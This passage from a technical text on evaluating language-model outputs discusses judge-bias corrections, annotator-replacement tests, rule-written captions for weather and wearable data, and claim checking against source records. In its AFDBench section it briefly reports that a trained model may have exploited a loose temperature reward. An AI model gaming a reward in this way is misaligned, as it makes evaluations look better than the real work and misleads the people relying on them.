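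Recent applications show how much a correction depends on the human sample. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar, then corrected the results for 65,704 pairs using 164 human-checked pairs. None of the checked pairs came from two human reviewers, so the paper describes applying the error rates to such pairs as plausible but untested. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), correction reduced a difference between two conditions from 0.113 to 0.032, with an interval from −0.146 to 0.197. With only 48 checked answers per condition, the interval was too wide to show whether the conditions differed.

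Removing a suspected bias without checking it against human scores can make a judge's scores less accurate. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) adjusted judges' scores to try to remove their preference for long answers. For machine-written summaries, human scores also rose with length (correlation 0.79), so the adjustment removed some real differences in quality from the scores and made it harder to find the best summaries.

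### When a model may replace a human annotator

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask whether a model is a reasonable substitute for one more human annotator. Their test needs at least three people who label the same items, and they recommend 50 to 100 items. It works as follows:

1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each item, measure how well the model's label matches the remaining annotators' labels, and how well the absent annotator's label does.
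3. Calculate how often the model does at least as well as the absent annotator, and how often the reverse is true. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the model's share is higher than the person's share minus a margin ε. The margin reflects the cost of human labels: 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, and adjust for the number of tests.
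6. Accept the model if it passes against at least half of the annotators.

The margin of 0.2 is generous. Suppose three forecasters label 100 harbour days. When the model is compared with each forecaster in turn, it is closer to the other two on 12 days, further away on 18 and tied on 70. Counting ties for both, the forecaster does at least as well as the model on a share of 0.88 of the days, and the model does at least as well as the forecaster on 0.82, a difference of 0.06. The test statistic is (0.06 − 0.2)/0.055, or about −2.6, so the model passes against all three forecasters, even though it was further away more often than it was closer in each comparison.

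Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. The results depended heavily on the question. For images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on colour, but models did poorly on shape. Only Gemini 1.5 Flash passed on describing abstract shapes in free text, the task closest to writing summaries.

The test treats the annotators' collective answer as the best available estimate of the truth. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, a model that always gives the majority's answer gets the best possible result. A labeller that follows a published definition of "evening" will therefore do badly if none of the three forecasters uses the word that way, even if users prefer that definition. Few models pass when annotators disagree a lot.

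*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a newer version that does not need the same people to label every item. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's, and checks that disagreement rises by no more than 10%. Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35%) with a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 95 (47%) with the best prompt for each. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets. About 100 items were often enough for the test.

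On one image dataset with an independent answer key, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average annotator, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. But in simulations, a model that answered at random could pass when human agreement was very low (a Krippendorff's alpha below 0.1), so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

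A model that passes the test proposed by Calderon and colleagues can still give unfairly high scores to student models trained on text it wrote. Their claim that researchers can rely on a model's labels once it passes is therefore too strong when the labels will be used to score a student model.

### Conclusions that change with the labeller or prompt

In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues measured how often model labels lead researchers to the wrong conclusion. They had 18 models repeat 37 labelling tasks from the social sciences and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos lean further right than another's. A conclusion counted as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels. This happened in about 31% of cases for the best models and 50% for the smallest.

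By choosing among the models and a few prompt wordings, a researcher could get a significant result for 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none. With only the seven best models, this was still possible for 70%. For 68% of the real effects, some combination of model and prompt gave a significant effect in the opposite direction.

Mistakes were most common when the result was close to the significance threshold. Some of these are less serious than they sound, since a tiny change in the labels can move a result across the threshold. But clear effects also disappeared or changed direction, and on some tasks, labels that were more than 93% accurate still led to wrong conclusions about half the time. The best models in the study are now old, so current ones may do better, although gains from larger models were already shrinking.

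When researchers used 100 human labels and no model labels, they found a significant effect in about 10% of cases where none existed, compared with 30–40% when they combined human and model labels without a correction. Corrections similar to PPI also kept false positives low, but they raised the rate of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points. A wide interval after correction is therefore normal. For the harbour test, researchers should choose the labeller and prompt before they see any student's score, then report the results for every combination they tried.

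### What no correction repairs

All these methods treat the human labels as correct, but even random human errors can distort a corrected score. In Spiliopoulou and colleagues' study of self-preference, the trained raters matched a more expert team 91% of the time on average. If a human key is wrong on 9% of true-or-false questions, then by the earlier formula for unrelated errors, a student that is right 90% of the time would score only 0.83, and a larger human sample would not remove this error.

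Anchoring is worse because it also makes the result look more precise. Suppose the forecasters see the labeller's answers first and accept half of those they would otherwise have changed. The two keys then disagree on 17 days instead of 34, the score falls by only 3.5 points, to about 0.81, and the standard error shrinks from 0.029 to 0.021. The tests for replacing annotators have the same weakness.

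A correction can also go out of date. If the share of stormy days rises from 20% to 40%, the labeller's key raises the score by an average of 11 points instead of 7, and the old correction leaves it 4 points too high. A new version of the labeller can also make the correction wrong if it labels the later days but not the human-labelled sample. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend PPI to certain kinds of shift, but researchers first have to notice the change, which usually takes some new human labels.

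## Alternatives: rule-written labels and scoring against the record

A team worried about a labelling model's biases can also avoid using a language model. Code can write the labels by fixed rules, or it can score a student model's text directly against the source record, without a reference text. Both approaches remove the language model's preferences, but rules also have biases.

### WeatherGov: forecasts that software probably wrote

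WeatherGov, a widely used dataset, shows how easily researchers can overlook rule-written text. Liang, Jordan and Klein built it for *Learning Semantic Correspondences with Less Supervision* (2009), using local forecasts from weather.gov, the website of the US National Weather Service. The forecasts covered 3,753 towns and cities over three days in February 2009. Each of the 22,146 examples pairs a short text with hourly values for temperature, wind, cloud and chance of rain, condensed into 36 records. The team wanted a program to learn which words refer to which records. Other researchers later used the dataset to build systems that write forecasts.

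Liang and colleagues treated the texts as human writing. Their program learned that a minimum temperature of 13 tends to be written as 13 or slightly lower, while a wind of 13 mph is mostly written as 13 or 15. They took this as a sign that forecasters state cautious lower bounds and often round wind speeds to multiples of five. A year later, *Bootstrapping Semantic Analyzers from Non-Contradictory Texts* (Titov and Kozhevnikov, 2010) also called the texts "human-written weather forecasts".

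In 2017, Reiter argued in *You Need to Understand your Corpora! The Weathergov Example* that a rule-based program had probably written most of the WeatherGov texts. Such programs had produced forecasts for single places since the early 1990s, and most large weather agencies used them. If Reiter is right, the systems trained on WeatherGov had recovered rules that someone else wrote by hand, even though most of the papers presented their methods as a way to avoid writing rules. The forecasters' apparent caution about temperatures may also have been a software setting.

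Reiter contacted Percy Liang, who agreed that in retrospect a rule-based system had probably produced the texts. It remains unknown how much forecasters edited them afterwards, and Reiter acknowledged that he was guessing. Official documents are consistent with this account but don't prove it. The National Weather Service (2012) required its offices to use software to format text drawn from digital forecast databases, but that directive came three years after Liang and colleagues collected their data. A design document from the agency lists a table for converting cloud cover into words and a ranked set of summary phrases, both typical of a rule-based system.

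The published examples are also ambiguous. In one, the text gives the same wind range as the data, 11 to 14 mph. In another, which also seems to be an original forecast, 14 to 22 mph becomes "between 15 and 20 mph". A single rule is unlikely to produce both. Local offices may have set up their software differently, or people may have edited some of the texts.

*Exploiting a parallel TEXT*, by Sripada, Reiter and colleagues, describes the Aberdeen collection of forecasts known to be written by people, each paired with the data that the forecaster inspected. But Reiter notes that the meteorologists often wrote a forecast by copying and editing a similar one.

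WeatherGov shows that a test can be circular without a language model, and the earlier formula for a student's probabilities makes clear when this happens. A fixed rule gives each record exactly one label, so p(y|r) is always 1 or 0, and the formula becomes

p(y|x) = Σ p(r|x),

where the sum runs over the records for which the rule writes y. The satellite student wrote "blustery" with probability 0.35 because the labeller used the word for only half of all wet afternoons. If a rule uses it for every wet afternoon, the probability becomes 0.7, which is simply the chance of a wet afternoon given the clouds. The rule has taken word choice out of the problem. But a student that receives the table already has the record, so it has nothing left to learn except the rule. The systems trained on WeatherGov were in that position, as was the farm-forecast model in FUTURAL if software wrote its training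 bulletins.

### Rule-written captions for wearable data

The captions in *SensorLM* also come from fixed rules. The input is a day of data from a Fitbit or Pixel watch, with 26 measurements for every minute, and code describes each day at three levels:

| Level | What the code does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Computes the mean, maximum, minimum and standard deviation of each measurement | "Heart rate average 88.7, reaching a maximum of 134.9" |
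| Structural | Finds trends and spikes | "A peak is detected for steps at minute 720" |
| Semantic | Adds recorded activities, sleep and moods, with times | "Outdoor Bike was recorded between minute 1121 and 1133" |

The semantic captions name activities, which the measurements do not include. These names made a large difference when the team tested the model on 20 activities. The team used AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing would score 0.5. A model trained on statistical and structural captions scored 0.49, semantic captions alone gave 0.71, and semantic plus structural captions gave 0.84. Adding statistical captions to those two lowered the score to 0.66, so a team that writes rules still has to decide which facts belong in a label.

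*SensorLM* also reports a matching test that is close to circular. The model had to match each day of data to its caption among about 40,000, and its first choice was right 96.1% of the time. The days came from people outside the training set, but the same rules generated the captions for both training and testing. A high score therefore shows mainly that the model learned the captioning rules.

Tests with other labels are more informative. For the results below, the team kept each model's representation of the data fixed and trained only a simple classifier on it. The last column gives the best result from three models trained without captions.

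| Task | SensorLM (AUROC) | Best model without captions |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising 20 activities | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| Predicting a hypertension diagnosis | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Predicting an anxiety diagnosis | 0.65 | 0.66 |

The captions named activities but never diagnoses. SensorLM has a large lead on activities but almost none on the two self-reported conditions. One day of watch data may reveal little about blood pressure or anxiety, but someone who looked only at the matching test would still have expected much better results.

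TimeCap, Rosenblattl and colleagues' system, keeps these three levels and adds a fourth that combines several measurements. The caption for a recorded walk, for example, includes the heart rate, steps and distance from the same period. The team applied the rules to weekly tables of 168 hours by 19 channels, where a channel is one kind of data from an iPhone or Apple Watch. The code produced 7,005,763 captions from the data of 2,081 people, or about 48 per weekly table.

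Similar rules would be easy to write for the harbour day. A statistical caption would give a temperature range of 7.4 to 14.8 °C, and a structural one would give a wind peak of 13 m/s at 15:00. A caption across channels might read "rain from 14:00 to 19:00, with winds up to 13 m/s". The term "cold front" could not appear in any of these captions, because no rule includes it.

Rosenblattl and colleagues argue that captions written by language models "partly turn evaluation into distillation of the captioning model". Their rules have the advantage of being unrelated to any language model that a test might compare. But a student trained on TimeCap captions and tested on more of them would still get credit for imitating its labeller, as with WeatherGov. The stronger argument for rules is that people can inspect them, whereas it is much harder to find out why a language model wrote "blustery".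 Every caption traces back to a rule and a threshold, and anyone with the data can change the threshold and regenerate all seven million captions.

#### A test on health outcomes

Rosenblattl and colleagues avoided circular testing by using participants' answers to health surveys in an app as labels. None of these answers appear in the captions. The team trained pairs of language models to predict the answers from a week of data. Both models in a pair had the same design, but one learned only from survey answers, while the other also learned from captions.

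The model with captions did better in 29 of 32 comparisons, which covered eight yes-or-no outcomes, two model sizes and two measures of accuracy. The outcomes included four conditions that neither model had trained on, such as diabetes and atrial fibrillation.

The count of 29 overstates the evidence because the two measures use the same predictions and all the comparisons draw on the same group of people. Some conditions were also rare. For atrial fibrillation, the smaller model's AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.68, but only 15 of the 464 people tested had reported the condition. On the two outcomes with more than two levels, body-mass category and happiness, captions helped the larger model and hurt the smaller one.

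It is also unclear why the captions helped. When the team retrained the smaller model with one type of caption at a time, each type raised the average AUROC by 0.019 to 0.032. Because such different captions produced similar gains, some of the benefit may come from extra training on the data, whatever the captions describe. A run with captions from the wrong weeks would test this. Rosenblattl and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not try model-written captions of the same data, so their experiment supports the claim that rule-written captions are useful for training but can't show that they are better than a language model's.

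### What fixed rules cost

Fixed rules produce repetitive text. TimeCap has 20 sentence patterns for each type of caption, so a student model trained on its captions will learn those patterns and may handle other wording poorly. Mistakes in the patterns also repeat. One SensorLM pattern begins "An decreasing trend" whenever the code uses it for a falling value.

Somebody also has to choose the thresholds that decide what counts as an event. TimeCap reports a heart-rate spike only if it reaches 100 beats per minute and the peak stands out by at least 5. For steps, the team set the threshold at 100 per minute, a common rule of thumb for walking at moderate intensity. The breathing signal in a smaller laboratory dataset had no standard unit, so the team chose a value by judgement. If a harbour rule reported wind peaks only from 15 m/s, the captions would contain no wind event for the stormy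 afternoon, but a threshold of 10 m/s would include it.

Rules can also mislabel gaps in the data. Rosenblattl and colleagues remove days with too little data, but they warn that a stretch of zeros on a remaining day can still produce a caption about an event that never happened. They suggest checking whether data are available before detecting events. Without that check, the error is label bias, because the same kind of gap can cause it every time.

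The most serious drawback of simple rules is that they don't rank facts by importance. TimeCap's 48 captions a week include nothing to show which matter to a doctor or the person wearing the watch. On the harbour day, a rule that treats every channel alike would give the temperature range the same prominence as the peak wind.

Better rules can include some judgement, as those in the Aberdeen forecast generator did after years of study of how forecasters write. Readers preferred its texts to human ones, although Reiter cautions that the forecasters varied in skill and worked under heavy time pressure. Rules of that quality take expert work for each new subject, whereas a language model needs only a new prompt. TimeCap takes less work to reuse than such rules. The team applied it to the laboratory dataset by redefining the channels and their settings, but this carried over the method for finding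 events, not a judgement about which events matter there.

No rule could match everyone's sense of which facts are important, because people choose different ones. Titov and Kozhevnikov showed people the weather from some of the WeatherGov examples as icons and numbers, and had them write new forecasts. Within each group of texts about the same weather, the overlap in the facts mentioned was below 35%, and around 60% of the facts appeared in only one text. The groups averaged only 2.5 texts, but the low overlap is another reason to use several references for each example.

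### Checking claims against the record

Code can also do the scoring. It takes one claim at a time from the student's text and checks it against the source record. Suppose the student with the harbour photographs writes, "Most of the rain fell before 16:00." The check has four steps:

1. Put the claim in a fixed form: rain, share of the day's total, before 16:00, more than half.
2. Add the rain in the rows before 16:00, which gives 0.6 + 4.2 = 4.8 mm.
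3. Divide by the day's total, which gives 4.8/9.8 = 0.49.
4. Compare the result with 0.5. The claim is false.

The claim has to be checked against the record, because the labeller's summary never mentions how much rain fell before 16:00. Thousands of other claims that appear in no label could be checked the same way. The wording of the claim hardly matters either, since "More than half the rain came before four o'clock" leads to the same calculation.

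The example also shows how a checker can go wrong. The student was off by one percentage point, but no photograph shows rainfall to a tenth of a millimetre, so a fair checker would allow a margin, which is another threshold somebody has to set. The code must also interpret the table's times correctly. Each row in the harbour table covers the hour that starts at the time shown. If the code treated it as the hour ending then, it would add the 3.1 mm from the 16:00 row and get 7.9/9.8, or 81%. It would then mark the false claim as true, and repeat the mistake for every student.

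The checker should skip claims about fog or fronts, which can't be checked against the table. Code can check a weather term such as "strong winds" only after the team defines it, for example as 11 m/s or more.

Omissions are a bigger problem, since a text of vague but true statements scores 100% for accuracy. A second score can measure coverage, for instance the share of five required facts that the text includes. For the student with photographs, the required facts should be ones that a camera could plausibly reveal. Emphasis is harder to measure. "It was dry for 19 of the day's 24 hours" is true but misleading as a summary of a day with a storm.

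#### Who extracts the claims?

The arithmetic needs no language model, but extracting claims from free text usually does. CaTS-Bench, for example, uses Gemini to find the numbers when it scores stated statistics. Mistakes in this smaller task can still affect scores. The model may skip a false claim, or silently correct one by recording 13 m/s where the student wrote 13 km/h. If it skips claims at random, the average accuracy hardly changes. If it extracts claims more accurately from text in its own style, students that write in that style again get an advantage.

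A claim extractor is easier to check than a judge, because people only have to compare the extracted claims with the text, not decide how good the text is. Another option is to have the student fill in a short form alongside its summary, with fields such as the wettest hour and the wind strength. Code can then score the form directly, but the form and the summary might not match, so a sample of summaries still needs checking.

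Rules can extract simple claims, as *SynopticBench* does for high- and low-pressure systems. Its score, SPACE, looks for terms such as "trough" and "ridge" and links each to a place named in the same sentence. It then looks for the same kind of system in a related place in the forecaster's text, so that Denver can match Colorado. The score is

s = s_m · r_c.

Here r_c is coverage, the share of systems across the two texts that have a match in the other text, and s_m measures whether the matched systems have the same balance of highs and lows in both. If the student mentions two systems, the forecaster mentions four, and both of the student's have a match, coverage is (2 + 2)/(2 + 4), or 0.67. Invented and omitted systems both lower coverage.

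The results are a reason not to trust a score just because it uses rules. On individual discussions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.201, the same as a random old discussion from the same place and month. Gemini may have been no better than an old forecast at placing pressure systems, or a handful of terms may be too coarse to show the difference. SPACE also compares the student's text with the forecaster's rather than with the weather data, so it penalizes the student for correctly mentioning a pressure system that the forecaster left out.

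### Separate scores for accuracy, style and grounding

Singh, Luitel and colleagues (2026) use three scores in *AFDBench* because a single score can hide what a student model has learned. They paired 7,732 forecast discussions by National Weather Service forecasters with data from Google's WeatherNext 2 model, using one moment in the forecast for each discussion. They then trained a small language model by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several attempts and code gives higher rewards to better ones. The scores come from 1,033 discussions by two offices left out of the training data.

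| Score | What it measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met-Align | Share of the two- and three-digit numbers in the forecaster's text that the model's text also contains | 14.1% | 13.7% |
| Style-Align | Share of the forecaster's technical terms, from a list of 11, that the model also uses | 0.318 | 0.619 |
| Input-Grounding | Average of three checks against the weather data: temperature, wind direction and pressure | 0.881 | 0.940 |

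Reporting the three scores separately is useful because style improved greatly while agreement on numbers did not improve at all, and an average would have hidden this. Singh and colleagues explain that the forecasters' discussions cover several days of weather, whereas the student model received data for a single time. Most of the forecasters' numbers were therefore missing from its input.

The individual scores are crude, though. The temperature check gives full marks if any number in the text is within 3 °F of the input temperature. If the input is 14.8 °C (58.6 °F), a "60% chance of rain" would pass. Style-Align counts words such as "trough" and "advection" without checking whether they make sense, so a bare list of the 11 terms would get a perfect score. Met-Align ignores what a number refers to, so a wind of 15 mph can match a temperature of 15 °F.

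AFDBench is also circular, although no language model does the grading. During training, code rewarded the model for writing a number close to the input temperature, giving the right wind direction and pressure pattern, and using technical vocabulary. Two of the three test scores check nearly the same things. Singh and colleagues raise the possibility that the model learned to exploit the temperature reward, which was at its maximum from the first step. They take the grounding score of 0.940 on new offices as a sign of real understanding, but that score comes from the same loose checks. Forecasters did not grade any of the texts. Testing the model with different checks from those used in the reward would have been more convincing.

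### The Shipping Forecast: human texts and exact words

Sometimes an archive already contains human-written texts that can serve as labels, so neither a language model nor a rule has to write them. Steele and colleagues, from Britain's Met Office and Amazon Web Services, used about 1,500 archived bulletins from the Shipping Forecast, each for one sea area, from December 2024 to February 2025. They compared two ways of giving a model the weather data. A text-based model had 21 worked examples in its prompt and received a description that code had written from the data. A video-based model, which the team fine-tuned on the archive, received one- or two-second clips in which each frame showed one hour of weather.

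The evaluation counted exact word matches between the model's text and the forecasters' text. Words missing from the model's text lowered its recall, and extra words lowered its precision. F1 combines the two.

| Part of the forecast | Text-based model (F1) | Video-based model (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Sea state | 75% | 59% |
| Visibility | 75% | 64% |
| Weather | 42% | 44% |
| Wind | 57% | 40% |
| Average | 62% | 52% |

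For sea state, 89% of the video-based model's words were right, but it produced only 44% of the forecasters' words. The ten-point gap between the models doesn't isolate the effect of using text or video. The text-based model was larger, and its input gave a low and a high estimate from a set of forecasts, while the clips showed only the middle one. The team also shuffled the bulletins before splitting them, so neighbouring sea areas from the same day could be divided between the training and test sets. That would mostly help the fine-tuned video model, which still scored lower than the text-based one.

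Steele and colleagues decided against a language-model judge because the Shipping Forecast is so specific and structured. They also considered BERTScore but found it too lenient for a text that demands extreme precision. "Good" and "moderate" mean similar things in ordinary English, but in the forecast they are different categories of visibility. Exact matching is reasonable here because the format gives forecasters no good reason to vary their wording. Wind strength follows the Beaufort scale, visibility has four categories, and the weather description has at most five words.

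Exact matching can still score a partly wrong forecast above an incomplete one. If the forecaster wrote "moderate or poor", a model that writes "moderate or good" matches two of three words and gets an F1 of 0.67. A model that writes just "moderate" gets 0.5, although it doesn't wrongly forecast good visibility. The score also rewards memorised phrases. For every part of the bulletin except pressure, 30 passes through the training data gave better results than stopping early, which is the usual way to prevent memorisation. Steele and colleagues attribute this to the limited vocabulary and the need for exact words. Learning the house style is part of writing the Shipping Forecast, but for open-ended summaries the same training would mostly teach a model the labeller's habits.

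Even when people write the reference texts, the score measures agreement with what forecasters predicted, not with the weather itself. A model that correctly predicted a stronger wind than the forecasters did would lose points.

The designers of a harbour test could use the fixed vocabulary without the archive by asking each student to give the peak wind as a Beaufort number alongside its free-form summary. A wind of 13 m/s is force 6, so code could check the answer against the Beaufort table and give partial credit to a student that wrote 5, which is one step away.
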